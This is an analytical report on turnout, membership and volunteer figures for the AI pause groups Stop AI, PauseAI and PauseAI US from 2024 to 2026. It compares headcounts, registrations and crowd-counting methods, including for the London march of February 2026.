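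The headcount of about 35 comes from *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*, an article in Golden Gate Xpress, San Francisco State University's student newspaper. KQED reports that Reichstadter chained the front doors shut and Kirchner used a bullhorn to invite everyone who agreed with them to join in. Stop AI had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Golden Gate Xpress counted only five at the entrance, so about 30 people protested without joining the blockade.

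OpenAI called the police. Officers told the people at the doors that they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. If they stayed, they could face six months in jail or a $1,000 fine. Police arrested three of the five, then cut the chain with bolt cutters. KTVU also reports three arrests, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, but does not cite it for a crowd estimate. The blockade is unlikely to have kept many people from work, because OpenAI's offices were closed that day.

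Stop AI members Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher, later faced trial together. They were probably not the same three people police arrested in February, because KQED names Reichstadter and Kaufmyn among those detained and Golden Gate Xpress describes the arrest of Derek Allen. Kirchner's charges may therefore all have come from 2024.

*Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) places the chaining of the doors in 2024, but KQED's dated photographs and the evidence at Kaufmyn's trial place it in February 2025. Anyone who relied on both Levy and KQED could easily count one blockade twice.

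### Why did the event page list 75 people?

The event page for February 22 shows "75 Went", more than twice the reporter's count. As with PauseCon London, this is most likely the number of people who registered, since a street protest has no entrance where someone could check names. The label most likely changed from "Going" to "Went" after the event, as Stop AI's page for another protest, saved beforehand, shows "23 Going".

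The reporter counted 35 protesters, but 75 people had registered, so at least 40 of them were missing at the time of the count. If a quarter of the crowd had come without registering, about 49 were missing.

The protest was due to last two hours, so the reporter may have missed people who came at another time. If another 10 or 15 people arrived late or left early, total attendance would be 45 to 50, still well short of 75. The reporter could have miscounted by five or ten, but hardly by 40.

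The two causes may have widened the gap. Someone who was upset about Balaji's death could register to support his family without planning to travel to Mission Bay. Others may have registered for the legal protest described on the event page, then stayed away when they heard that people were going to risk arrest. Nobody has published a survey of the people who registered, so these explanations are guesses. Ordinary no-shows could account for most of the gap, as they may have at DeepMind in June 2025.

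### Monthly protests and the end of 2025

Stop AI continued to protest outside OpenAI after February. ABC7 News' *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence* (2025) covered a protest there in late May but gave no headcount. Stop AI announced another for July 25, and by November Levy was describing a monthly protest. KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026) describes an evening protest outside OpenAI, also without a headcount.

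The event page for a legal Stop AI protest on January 10, 2025, where the group planned only to hold signs, lists 18 people as "Went". Four more event pages, with no visible date, list 13, 23, 40 and 42. All four mention a prediction by Sam Altman that AGI would arrive in 2025, so they probably date from that year or slightly earlier. Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, hosted the protest with 42. He joined the group in June 2025, so it probably took place in the second half of the year.

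These registration numbers probably overstate turnout, since the headcount was 47% of registrations on February 22 and about 60% at DeepMind in June. At those rates, 42 registrations would mean 20 to 25 protesters, 40 would mean 19 to 24, and 13 would mean six to eight. Two protests are too few to establish a general rate, and a monthly protest with regular participants might have fewer no-shows. Even without this adjustment, none of the other pages comes near the 75 of February.

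Stop AI also held a press conference before a court hearing on November 21, and its event page lists 18 people for it. On December 4 police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI's headquarters, where a judge had forbidden him to go. The group's last public event of the year was a vigil at City Hall, with lanterns and a prayer for everyone's lives, including those of AI company employees. We found no headcount for the vigil.

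| Date | Stop AI protest or event | Registrations | Headcount | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | Road blockade, OpenAI | No figure found | No figure found | No figure found |
| September 24, 2024 | Entrance blockade, OpenAI | No figure found | No figure found | No figure found |
| October 21, 2024 | Entrance blockade, OpenAI | No figure found | No figure found | No figure found |
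| January 10, 2025 | Legal protest, OpenAI | 18 | No figure found | No figure found |
| February 22, 2025 | Protest and blockade, OpenAI | 75 | About 35 | 3 |
| Late May 2025 | Protest, OpenAI | No figure found | No figure found | No figure found |
| July 25, 2025 | Protest, OpenAI | No figure found | No figure found | No figure found |
| Unknown, probably 2025 | Four protests, OpenAI | 13, 23, 40 and 42 | No figure found | No figure found |
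| November 2025 | Press conference before the hearing | 18 | No figure found | No figure found |
| December 4, 2025 | Reichstadter's protest, OpenAI | No figure found | No figure found | 1 |
| End of 2025 | Vigil, City Hall | No figure found | No figure found | No figure found |

One or more of the four undated protests may be the same as those in May and July, so the rows can't be added up to get the total number of protests.

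### The core group and the trial

Very few people did most of Stop AI's work. When Hall joined in June 2025, he moved into a house with the three people KALW calls its core members, and none of the four had a day job. KQED wrote in December that Stop AI consisted mostly of a small group who had once lived together in West Oakland.

This core soon shrank. Reichstadter left in August amid internal disputes, according to UnHerd. In November the group expelled Kirchner after he hit Hall several times, by Hall's account, in an argument over access to its funds. Both men were co-founders, so they were probably among the three core members. If they were, the household of four lost half its members in about four months. Kirchner then disappeared, and Stop AI warned the police about him, which led OpenAI to lock down its offices.

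By early 2026 the group was regrouping, with advice from members of Extinction Rebellion, and had cancelled at least one protest at OpenAI. But about 20 members still joined Kaufmyn on the steps of City Hall when her trial opened later that year, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Reichstadter was also there, and the article describes him as affiliated with the group again.

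The difference between four members and 20 people does not show growth, because the four lived together and worked on the campaign full-time, whereas the 20 had turned up for one morning. The press conference of November 2025 is a closer comparison, but its figure of 18 is for registrations and may represent only about ten people. Gazetteer SF, the only news outlet at the 2026 event, called it poorly attended, like most of Stop AI's events. Kaufmyn blamed short notice, since she had learned the date only the previous Thursday. Still, the turnout of 20 suggests that the group did not lose most of its active supporters when it lost Kirchner.

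A jury convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026 of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She later served a two-week sentence in the county jail. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* reports that she is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. But Reichstadter was held without bond in the same jail in December 2025 after his arrest at OpenAI, so she may instead be the first to serve a sentence for it.

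### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter began his hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on September 1, according to UnHerd, though PauseAI's newsletter implies September 2. He took only vitamins and electrolytes, and stopped after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not responded to his request for a meeting.

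Levy lists Reichstadter's hunger strike among Stop AI's actions. But if UnHerd is right that he had left the group the month before the strike, it seems more accurate to count it as one man's protest.

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, announced a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office on September 5. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam two days later to join him. No end date was found for either strike, but Trazzi's lasted at least until its third day, when someone from PauseAI interviewed him. PauseAI, which did not organize the strikes, expressed respect for the three strikers and said they were acting on their own behalf.

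The number of hunger strikers is therefore three, in two cities and two countries. Only Reichstadter's strike has a known length.

### What a headcount misses

A headcount gives a hunger striker the same weight as someone who stopped by for ten minutes with a sign. The three hunger strikers were far fewer than the crowd of February 22, but they gave up much more than most of that crowd did. If 35 people had stayed for the full two hours in February, they would have protested for a total of 70 hours. Reichstadter would have spent 90 hours outside Anthropic even at only three hours a day, and he was also going without food.

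It also leaves out people who may want a ban on AGI as much as Kaufmyn does but cannot risk a criminal record, such as parents or immigrants on visas. The five people at OpenAI's doors were the minimum number of committed supporters, and the real number could have been several times higher.

Blockades and hunger strikes are not a good measure of growth. Reichstadter was a defendant over all three blockades in 2024, chained the doors in February 2025, fasted in September and returned to OpenAI in December. Adding up the participants in these six actions would count him six times. The number of hunger strikers rose from zero to three within a week in September 2025, an increase that required only three people to decide to fast.

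Arrests are an even worse guide, because they depend on what the police and courts do. In February the five people at the doors could have avoided arrest by moving a few feet. In December a court order meant that Reichstadter risked arrest just by being there. Arrests may rise from one year to the next just because judges have banned more activists from a building.

Blockades and hunger strikes could still help a movement grow later by attracting attention. Reichstadter told KQED that people around the world had noticed the blockades, and several news outlets covered the hunger strikes. Trazzi later became the spokesman for the 2026 San Francisco marches. But Stop AI's own protests did not visibly grow in 2025 as a result of the attention, and no one has shown how many of the later marchers came because of a blockade or a hunger strike.

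## How many members, volunteers and chapters are there?

By its own count, PauseAI had over 600 members in September 2025, and chapters in 13 countries. Nobody outside the organisation has checked these numbers, and PauseAI had earlier claimed that more than 1,000 people had joined. PauseAI US has published how many local groups it has but not how many members, and Stop AI has published neither figure. Across the three groups, probably between 100 and 300 people volunteered regularly in late 2025.

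### PauseAI's figures by date

The 2023 Discord figure, which Volpicelli reported, and the number of chapters in March 2026 come from outsiders. All the other figures in this table are self-reported.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | About 140 | Discord members |
| Probably February to May 2024 | 1,000+ | People who "have joined" |
| Probably between spring 2024 and summer 2025 | 2,000+ | Discord members |
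| Probably between spring 2024 and summer 2025 | 100+ | Volunteers |
| September 2025 | Over 600 | Members |
| September 2025 | Over 700 | Signatures on PauseAI's statement |
| September 2025 | 13 | Countries with chapters |
| February 2026 | About 80 | People at PauseCon Brussels |
| March 2026 | 16 | National chapters, including PauseAI US |
| Mid-2026 | More than 15 | National groups |
| Mid-2026 | About 200 a month | Applications to volunteer |
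| Mid-2026 | More than 100 | Paying members in France |

PauseAI rarely dates the figures on its website, so some of these dates are estimates. In November 2024 PauseAI claimed on its donation page that "1000+ people" had joined and that it had organised "15+ protests in 7 countries". The figure of 1,000 probably dates from between February and May 2024. The page mentions that PauseAI became a registered foundation in February 2024, and the protest numbers match PauseAI's list of protests up to that month. The list has 15 entries, and its cities, including those announced for October 2023, are in seven countries: Belgium, the UK, the US, the Netherlands, Australia, Canada and Denmark. Text written after May 2024 would have given a higher number of countries, because PauseAI claimed protests in thirteen countries on a single day that month.

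In March 2026, the page still gave the same numbers of people and protests, although PauseAI had edited other parts of the text, for example by removing a sentence about not having enough money to hire full-time staff. A donor reading the page in 2026 would have seen figures that were about two years old. Someone comparing the two copies might also wrongly conclude from the unchanged figures that PauseAI had stopped growing.

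The figures of 2,000 Discord members and 100 volunteers come from PauseAI's roadmap, an undated list of achievements and spending plans. It was probably written before September 2025, because it includes a plan to hire an organising director and PauseAI had one by then. It puts media appearances at more than 40, compared with more than 30 on the donation page, so it is probably newer than that page.

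### How can 600 members follow 1,000 joiners?

In its September 2025 newsletter, PauseAI cited 600 members as evidence of growth over the previous two years. It did not explain how it had counted them or mention the earlier figure of 1,000, so the 40% difference may not mean that it lost supporters.

PauseAI writes in its growth strategy that people who fill in the form on its website "become members". The form asks a few questions, such as where they live and how they can help, and PauseAI then invites them to its Discord server. By that definition, everyone who has joined is still a member, so the number should rarely fall.

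Most likely, the 1,000 were Discord members and the 600 were people who had filled in the form. The server had about 140 members in May 2023 and more than 2,000 at some point before September 2025, so it could easily have passed 1,000 in the spring of 2024. If the two figures did count different groups, the second could be lower without anyone having left.

American supporters may also account for part of the difference. In *Lack of local communities*, a thread on PauseAI's forum from around August 2025, an organiser replying to equal-aqua told people in the US to join PauseAI US's separate server. Americans who joined PauseAI in 2023 may therefore have been among the 1,000 but not the 600. PauseAI could also have removed duplicates and people who no longer answered its messages. It has not confirmed any of these explanations, and a real fall in membership remains possible, though less likely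 because the number of chapters grew over the same period.

PauseAI does not consider everyone on its Discord server a member. After a man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in April 2026, PauseAI said that he had joined the server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had never been a member, Fortune reported. PauseAI had an obvious reason to define membership narrowly in that case, and it has a reason to define it broadly when it asks for donations. But the narrow definition is also more sensible, because anyone can join the server, including journalists, critics and people who never return.

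A director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* in 2026, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in the risk of extinction than in other problems with AI. They may still want a pause, but it would be wrong to assume that all 600 members joined for the same reason as the founders.

Members may also be unwilling to protest. On a podcast in 2024, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said the group's protests were small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. If she is right, membership could grow for some time without much effect on turnout.

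### Signatures

PauseAI's statement calling for a pause treaty had over 700 signatures in September 2025, slightly more than the number of members. At least 100 or so signatories were therefore not members, and more if some members did not sign.

Most people had signed before PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its demand that month. PauseAI made the change because some readers had taken the word to mean that the pause would be short, and it invited anyone who objected to withdraw their name. It has not published how many people withdrew.

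PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* reports that two months later, 108,738 people had signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support. PauseAI described this demand as closely aligned with its own, and many of its members signed. The statement had about 155 times as many signatures as the earlier 700, which suggests that the 700 are a poor measure of support for the idea, but it also had wide media coverage and signatories such as Prince Harry and Steve Wozniak.

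One commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* took the difference as a sign that people who agree with a pause don't want to associate with PauseAI. That may be part of the reason, but most of the 108,738 signers had probably never heard of PauseAI's statement, so the difference is better evidence of how many people will sign a famous petition than of how many have rejected PauseAI.

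### How many volunteers were active?

In its growth strategy, PauseAI distinguishes members from volunteers, who have found a team, agreed to give time and signed an agreement. By that definition, the "100+ volunteers" on the roadmap should all have done these things. PauseAI could have counted them, because it kept a database of its volunteers and their responsibilities. But on its organisation page, PauseAI tells people to "sign up as a volunteer" on the same form that makes them members, and someone from the onboarding team invites them to a one-on-one call only afterwards. A person could therefore call themselves a volunteer as soon as they had filled in the form.

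Even a correct count of signed agreements would not show how many people were still active. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI had recently introduced Activoice, a tool that lets supporters send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. The first campaign to use it produced PauseAI's "first actual participation numbers", because the group had no way to track participation before.

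This admission weakens the earlier claims. PauseAI wrote on its donation page that "many" of the 1,000 people who had joined were actively working on projects. It may have known the people on its teams and in its weekly calls, but it had no systematic record of who took part in its campaigns, so the claim about active members was an impression. The figure of 100 volunteers is more credible because PauseAI could have taken it from a list, though it doesn't show how many hours they worked.

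The new data also have limits. Da Rui and Fournes report that supporters in PauseAI's first internationally coordinated campaign, which concerned the AI summit in India, sent "thousands of emails" to politicians in fourteen countries. They do not say how many people sent them. If each supporter wrote to five politicians, 3,000 emails would have come from only 600 people. Someone who spends a minute on an email may also never do anything else for the group.

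In the comments on *Overview AI Safety Outreach Grassroots Orgs*, from the first half of 2025, the volunteer who led PauseAI's software team wrote that PauseAI and PauseAI US each had at most a few paid employees and truly full-time volunteers. Until December 2025, PauseAI had a leadership team of about twenty people who shared its management, and different members came to different meetings.

### More applicants in 2026

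By mid-2026, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer with PauseAI, according to da Rui and Fournes. The group had 600 members in September 2025, so three months of applications at that rate would equal its membership then.

The 200 are applications, probably made on the website's form, and some applicants will not answer when a volunteer contacts them, so membership did not necessarily double every three months. Da Rui and Fournes say newcomers are arriving faster than the federation can take them in. A year earlier, *Overview AI Safety Outreach Grassroots Orgs* had judged PauseAI the group best equipped to absorb new members. There is no monthly figure for 2025, so it is unclear whether applications had been rising steadily or jumped in 2026.

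The French figure is more reliable. In mid-2026, PauseAI France had more than 100 paying members and employed its own staff, and it had launched ten local groups since December. Payments are recorded, and people tend to cancel a subscription when they lose interest, so this count stays accurate longer than a list of everyone who ever filled in a form. The figure is still self-reported, and PauseAI has not said how much French members pay or how many there were in 2025.

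Attendance at PauseAI's training conferences also grew. About 80 people from fifteen countries came to PauseCon Brussels in February 2026, compared with 50 to 60 in London in June 2025. Most gave up a weekend and many had to travel, so attendance is a better measure of how many people are strongly committed than any membership list. One participant, a software developer who had joined PauseAI's Discord server in January, quit his job in March to volunteer full-time.

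### What is a chapter?

The number of chapters rose slowly. PauseAI had them in 13 countries in September 2025, and Longterm Wiki, a reference website, confirmed 16 names on PauseAI's list in March 2026:

- Ten were in the European Union or the UK: Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the UK.
- The other six were Australia, Canada, Kenya, Nigeria, Serbia and the US.

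PauseAI US is independent, so PauseAI may not have counted it among the 13 national groups. The number of groups grew from 13 to 16 if PauseAI US is counted in both totals, and from 13 to 15 if it is left out of both. A few months later, da Rui and Fournes mention "more than fifteen" national groups, which does not show further growth.

According to a PauseAI guide, a national chapter needs formal leadership, a signed agreement with PauseAI and approved founding documents, while a local community can be informal. These requirements make chapters easier to count than volunteers, but a group may be active for some time before it appears on the list. Attendees of PauseCon Brussels founded PauseAI Belgium within weeks of the event, but Belgium was not among the 16 chapters listed.

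Chapters differ greatly in size. Four people founded PauseAI Australia, and one of them still called it "a relatively small chapter" in 2026, when the French chapter had over 100 paying members.

Da Rui and Fournes write that chapters and local groups sometimes closed in the early years because one or two important volunteers became busy or moved away. Twelve chapters took part in the campaign on the India summit, so most of those on the list were active in early 2026. There is no similar evidence of how many of the 13 chapters counted in September 2025 were active.

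### PauseAI US

PauseAI US began to expand more systematically in the spring of 2025. In *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, from April of that year or slightly earlier, it invited applications from both undergraduates with a few months of campus organising and people with decades of experience. By 2026 PauseAI US said it had founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states.

The figure of 50 counts every group founded, however, so it may include some that no longer meet. Effective Altruism's *Local Group Leader*, a volunteer vacancy online in March 2026, describes PauseAI US as active in 20 cities. The vacancy may be older than the claim about 50 groups, but if the two date from the same time, more than half of the groups had closed or shared a city with another. Longterm Wiki had an even lower figure of six local groups, but its automated check found no evidence for that number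 on PauseAI's list of chapters.

Some of these groups are tiny. The organiser who replied to equal-aqua started "PauseAI Phoenix" as the only supporter in the state, and several months later the group had monthly meetings and "a handful of members". If each of the 50 groups had five members, PauseAI US would have 250 people in local groups. But Phoenix is only one example, and groups in San Francisco or New York are probably larger.

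We found no figure for how many members or volunteers PauseAI US had in 2024 or 2025, or for the size of its mailing list in 2025. Reletter's *PauseAI US*, a directory entry for the group's newsletter, lists issues from November and December 2025 and February 2026, each with five likes or fewer. Most readers never click a like button, so these counts can't be used to estimate the number of subscribers.

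The number of calls supporters made to politicians is a poor substitute for a headcount. In an older fundraising appeal, PauseAI US reported over a thousand calls, 500 of them against a plan to stop states from regulating AI. Callers had to report each call on a separate form, so the real number may have been higher. One person could also have made ten of the calls. The later total of over 5,000 includes emails, so the two figures do not show a fivefold increase in calls.

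### Stop AI

Stop AI has not published a membership figure for any year. Matthew Hall won its leadership election in the autumn of 2025, according to UnHerd, but the number of voters is unknown. By April 2026 it had five co-leaders, and Fortune quotes one of them as saying that some members were anxious about being publicly associated with the attack on Altman's home.

The best evidence of Stop AI's size is attendance at its events. About 20 members came to Kaufmyn's trial at short notice. They probably weren't the whole group, so a total of 20 to 50 active supporters seems plausible. Stop AI also has a public online forum, but joining it requires as little commitment as joining PauseAI's Discord server.

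### From joining a server to quitting a job

PauseAI's 100 volunteers, the leaders of 20 to 50 American groups and Stop AI's 20 to 50 supporters add up to 140 to 200 people. Some volunteers on PauseAI's list had probably stopped volunteering, while others had joined since the roadmap's last update, so 100 to 300 is a safer range for late 2025.

The table ranks the available figures from least to most commitment. Joining a server comes first because even an opponent of PauseAI can do it, whereas a signature at least expresses agreement. The order of the middle rows is debatable, since a French member who pays every year may be more committed than a volunteer who signed an agreement and then did little. The figures come from different years and organisations, so dividing one by another would not show what share of members become volunteers. The two British figures are Miller's estimates.

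| What a person has to do | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Join PauseAI's Discord server | 2,000+ | Before September 2025 |
| Sign PauseAI's statement | Over 700 | September 2025 |
| Become a member of PauseAI | Over 600 | September 2025 |
| Apply to volunteer for PauseAI | About 200 a month | Mid-2026 |
| Pay for membership of PauseAI France | More than 100 | Mid-2026 |
| Turn up fairly reliably when PauseAI UK asks | Perhaps 100 | 2026 |
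| Agree to give PauseAI time and join a team | 100+ | Before September 2025 |
| Attend a PauseAI training conference | About 80 | February 2026 |
| Work behind the scenes for PauseAI UK for over three hours a month | About 20 | 2026 |
| Lead a PauseAI US local group for 5 to 15 hours a week | Unknown; 20 cities or 50+ groups | 2026 |
| Work full-time for PauseAI or PauseAI US | A few in each | First half of 2025 |

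## How reliable are the turnout figures?

For crowds of up to about 50 people, the published figures for AI pause protests are probably accurate to within a few people. Larger crowds are harder to count. Estimates of the London march of February 28, 2026 range from about 200 people to "thousands", and the most likely peak is 250 to 300. Missing figures are a bigger problem than wrong ones. PauseAI's single-city protests and the three coordinated protest days whose cities are known add up to 55 local protests by the end of 2025, and only ten of these have any published attendance figure, even a vague one.

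### How to count a crowd

The best way to measure a crowd of 20 people is to count heads twice. This takes less than a minute, and most mistakes come from misjudging who is a protester and who is a reporter, a friend or a curious passer-by.

A march of 300 people is easier to count at a fixed point as it passes. If the marchers walk four abreast at a slow pace of one metre a second, with 1.5 metres between rows, the march is about 110 metres long and passes in just under two minutes. That is almost three people a second, too fast for most people to count live, but anyone with a phone can film the march and count from the video. Women's March SD's *Crowd Size Estimation Guidance*, written for protest organisers, recommends choosing the filming spots in advance and making sure someone captures the crowd at its largest. It also tells organisers to name their method whenever they publish a number.

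A march of 1,000 people would take about six minutes to pass a counter. Many people join or leave along a long route, so a second counter near the end helps.

The third method multiplies the area of a crowd by its density. According to Today I Found Out's *How Do the Media and Police Estimate Crowd Sizes?* (2014), it is named after Herbert Jacobs, who taught journalism at Berkeley in the 1960s and thought of it while watching Vietnam War protests from his office window. It works best for dense crowds that stand still and are too large to count. Analysts used an aerial photograph of the Women's March in Washington, coloured by density, to estimate a crowd of about 440,000 (WRVO, 2017).

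Estimating attendance by multiplying a crowd's area by its density makes sense only for crowds of about 1,000 or more, such as a rally in a square. With 300 people, a small mistake about density matters too much. If they cover 300 square metres, an observer who assumes two people per square metre instead of one will report 600.

### Do organisers exaggerate?

Organisers and police often give different turnout figures for very large demonstrations. At Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march in 2019, the organisers claimed 550,000 people and the police 190,000. A local technology company that combined manual counts with image-recognition software estimated 265,000, according to Donnelly, in *Using AI to estimate crowd sizes*. The organisers' figure was about twice this independent estimate, and the police figure was 28% below it. Donnelly describes both errors as typical of that march.

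Other comparisons are less clear. Kamala Harris's campaign reported 75,000 people at a Washington rally, while the permit listed 40,000 (Washingtonian, 2024). But the permit figure was a forecast, so the difference doesn't prove that the campaign exaggerated.

No similar comparison has turned up for crowds of a few dozen, and the Hong Kong ratio is a poor guide to them because small crowds are easier to check. A group that claimed 60 protesters and posted a photograph of 30 would embarrass itself, but nobody can check a claim of half a million from a photograph.

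Organisers can also mislead by leaving figures out. PauseAI has published no attendance figures for most of its protests, so anyone relying on organisers' figures would have few numbers to work with, though also few inflated ones to correct.

### The London march of February 28, 2026

At least nine people or organisations described the size of this march, more than for any earlier pause protest. The lowest figure, 100 activists, is for the warm-up rally on Pentonville Road at the start of the day, and comes from a mocking Spectator column, *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026). The march itself could have been much larger if many people arrived late or joined on the way.

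Real Media's *Pull the Plug* puts the march itself at "around a couple of hundred" people, as does MIT Technology Review. Another participant, sayyesdono, saw a few hundred people, according to *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*. The most careful estimate, in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) by a first-time protester, is about 300, with an 80% chance that the true number was between 200 and 500.

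PauseAI's same-day press release gives a turnout of "more than 300", and Transformer estimates 300 at the peak. The three estimates of 300 may not be independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Transformer doesn't explain its estimate, which it published after PauseAI's. The first-time protester is a friend of PauseAI UK's deputy director and showed her the post before publishing it. Real Media's lower figure is unlikely to be an attempt to belittle the march, because its article was sympathetic. A peak of 250 to 300 fits this evidence best, but anything from 200 to 350 is possible.

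If the peak was 300 and Pull the Plug's total of 500 for the whole day is also correct, 200 people must have taken part without being there at the peak. The assembly afterwards cannot account for all of them. People sat at "a dozen or so tables", according to *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, and the author's table had six people. Twelve tables of six would seat 72, which matches the "dozens" in Real Media. Even if nobody at the assembly had marched, about 130 other people must have missed the peak. With ten people at each table, the number would still be 80.

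Some people certainly joined or left during a walk of several hours through central London. But only about 100 were at the opening rally, and most people at the assembly had surely marched, so few can have gone home before the peak. A total of 320 to 400 for the day is more plausible than 500.

By March 3, Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) was reporting that up to 500 protesters "marched", probably because someone had repeated Pull the Plug's total without its definition. A reader who compared this total with the attendance of about 60 at DeepMind in 2025 would find an eightfold increase, but peak attendance at the two protests differed by a factor of four or five.

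A difference in definition cannot explain the "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's account. Even 2,000 people would be five times the highest plausible total for the day. Walking four abreast, they would have formed a column 750 metres long and taken over 12 minutes to pass. The volunteer who wrote the account was near the stewards at the front, where it is hard to see how long a march is, and was describing the atmosphere rather than reporting a count.

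| Source | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | 100 | Rally before the march |
| Real Media | Around a couple of hundred | March |
| MIT Technology Review | A couple of hundred | March |
| sayyesdono | A few hundred | March |
| Transformer | 300 | Peak |
| *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* | About 300 (200 to 500) | People who showed up |
| PauseAI | More than 300 | March |
| Pull the Plug | 500 | Whole day, with the assembly |
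| Intelligibberish | Up to 500 | March |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | "Thousands" | March |

### What sign-ups can show

Another saved copy of PauseAI's event page lists 92 sign-ups, rather than the 24 or 227 already mentioned. Neither saved copy has a visible date. A forecast of 92 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

Even a final count of 227 would not have been an upper limit on turnout, because Pull the Plug collected names on a separate form, *March Against The Machines*, which has no public counter. London therefore had more marchers than PauseAI had registrations. At the DeepMind protest in June 2025, the number of protesters was only about 60% of the number of registrations, and at the OpenAI protest that February it was about 47%.

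These earlier rates can also help estimate how many of the London marchers PauseAI brought. Miller estimates that it brought half, but a commenter on *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* guesses, based partly on sign-ups, that there were three Pull the Plug supporters for every PauseAI supporter. If the peak was 300, PauseAI brought 150 people by Miller's estimate and 75 by the commenter's.

If 47% to 60% of the 227 people who registered on PauseAI's page came, then between 107 and 136 people came through it, which is closer to Miller's estimate. The calculation is rough, because some of them may have cared more about Pull the Plug's demands, and other people may have come without registering anywhere. The first-time protester thought that about half the placards carried PauseAI's kind of message and a third carried Pull the Plug's branding, but the organisers were handing them out, so they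 don't reliably show which group people came to support.

### The "largest ever" protest

PauseAI and its collaborators have used the phrase "largest AI safety protest ever" since the group's first year. In October 2023, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* applied it to protests in seven cities combined, the day before they were due to take place. In 2025 PauseAI applied it to about 60 people outside DeepMind. That crowd was probably smaller than the worldwide total for May 2024, which was at least 70 if all fourteen protests took place. The 2025 claim can therefore be true only if it compares protests at a single location. Even then it is uncertain, because the "dozens" outside OpenAI in February 2024 could have been 70 people.

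The London march of 2026 was also called the largest before it took place. On its event page, PauseAI predicted the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. Evans recounts that the host of the warm-up rally congratulated about 100 people on joining the largest "anti-robot march" in history. PauseAI's press release that day called it the largest AI safety protest in the headline and the largest protest "focused specifically on AI" in the text. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller went further and called it the largest AI protest in the world.

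The narrowest of these claims is very probably true. No earlier AI safety protest in a single city is known to have drawn more than about 70 people, and even a low estimate for London is 200. The march may also have been larger than any of PauseAI's coordinated protest days, although the estimate for February 2025 goes up to 275.

The broader claims are doubtful. Protests "focused specifically on AI" could also include those by artists, workers or people living near a planned data centre, and PauseAI does not list the protests it compared. Checking the claim would require a worldwide list of AI protests with comparable headcounts, and no such list is known. In 2026, *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* limited the claim to one country, which makes it easier to check.

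In the press release, Miller also said that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last". This fits PauseAI UK's two most recent street protests, in June 2025 and February 2026, but not the earlier ones. London had about 20 protesters in both May 2024 and February 2025.

### Do independent datasets record these protests?

Two large projects that collect protest data may cover pause protests, but neither appears to have published a total for them. The Crowd Counting Consortium, led by academics at Harvard and the University of Connecticut, records protests in the United States and publishes its data for anyone to download. A reader could search the files for PauseAI US or Stop AI, but they would not include the London march.

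The Crowd Counting Consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0*, which cover 2021 to 2024, suit small protests well because they set no minimum crowd size, so one person with a sign qualifies. Coders ignore forecasts, note what each source reports, and then enter the lowest and highest estimates. If no source gives a size, they estimate it from photographs or video. If that fails, they use the number of people listed as having attended on a Facebook event page. Under these rules, Stop AI's 75 registrations would not count, because a reporter had counted 35 people.

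Coders convert vague words into the smallest number that fits. "Dozens" becomes 24, "a few dozen" 36, "hundreds" 200 and "thousands" 2,000. This keeps totals conservative, but it can badly distort the count for a single protest. Campbell reported "dozens" of people at the San Francisco march of March 21, 2026, but Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported nearly 200. The entry would range from 24 to about 200. However, Campbell may have been describing the gathering outside Anthropic's office before the march grew.

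The rules do not remove wild estimates either. If the London march had taken place in Boston, its entry would have had a low estimate of 100 or 200 and, because one volunteer wrote "thousands", a high estimate of 2,000.

The number of events in the dataset can also be misleading. Coders create a new record for each day of a protest that lasts several days, so Reichstadter's 30-day hunger strike could appear as 30 events with one participant each. The project also accepts submissions from the public, and Women's March SD advises organisers to send in their own estimates, so some of the dataset's turnout figures may come from the organisers themselves.

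ACLED, a nonprofit, monitors political violence and protest worldwide. It used to copy the crowd sizes its sources gave, but didn't treat size as a proper variable because the reporting was too inconsistent. Since July 2026, it has sorted protests into five size classes (ACLED, 2026): fewer than 20 people, 20 to 99, 100 to 999, 1,000 to 9,999, and 10,000 or more. A language model assigns the class from ACLED's written summary of the event, with 98% accuracy.

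These classes are too broad to measure the growth of pause protests. The 20 people in Parliament Square in February 2025 and the 60 or so at DeepMind four months later fall in the same class, so the classes would not show that turnout had tripled. Estimates of 200, 300 and 500 for the London march would also all fall in one class.

When no source gives a size, ACLED assumes 20 to 99 people, because it considers very small protests rare and expects reporters to mention the size of large ones. That may be true of protests in general, but four of the ten PauseAI protests with a known attendance had fewer than 20 people, so the default would probably overstate attendance at many of the other 45.

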